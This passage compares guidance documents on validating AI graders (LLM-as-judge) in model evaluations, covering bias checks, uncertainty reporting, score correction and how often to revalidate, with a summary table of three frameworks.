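In its official July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to check the grader for bias, and suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to make the grader's results more reliable. It also advises them to keep full logs for the grader as well as the model under test, and to record the model version, provider, prompts and exact code version. The guidance is fairly general, and does not say how many labels a validation needs or how large a bias is acceptable.

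*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed form with 45 questions. The form covers the model and prompts, as well as who will use the results, which configurations the evaluators tried and rejected, and what the criteria leave out. The paper also recommends testing a grader on both a random sample and deliberately difficult cases. This is a good way to find faults, but evaluators should estimate the average bias from the random sample alone, because the difficult cases would distort the estimate.

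Fiedler's checklist is the narrowest and the only one of the three that deals with the correction itself.

| | International Network | *LLJ Cards* | Fiedler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the grader | Comparison with human judgements on a representative sample | Tests of validity and reliability | Sensitivity, specificity and $J$, with intervals |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors or intervals | Statistical analysis where appropriate | Intervals, and which sources of error they include |
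| Correction | Optional | Any processing of the scores | The method, the number of labels, and whether systems share them |
| Validating again | Periodic human review | In each new context, and on a stated plan for graders in continuing use | For each system compared, until the error rates prove stable |

None of them sets a timetable for repeating the check. Chehbouni and colleagues criticise treating a grader as valid because an earlier study validated it on another task, but they leave the interval between checks to the user. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* instead recommends using AI graders for cheap screening and collecting fresh human labels on both versions' answers before deciding on an important release.

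It also recommends monitoring the grader by regrading a fixed set of answers. This needs no new labels, and any change in the scores beyond rerun error must come from the grader or its settings. But the set contains only old answers, so it cannot show how the grader scores a new system's mistakes.
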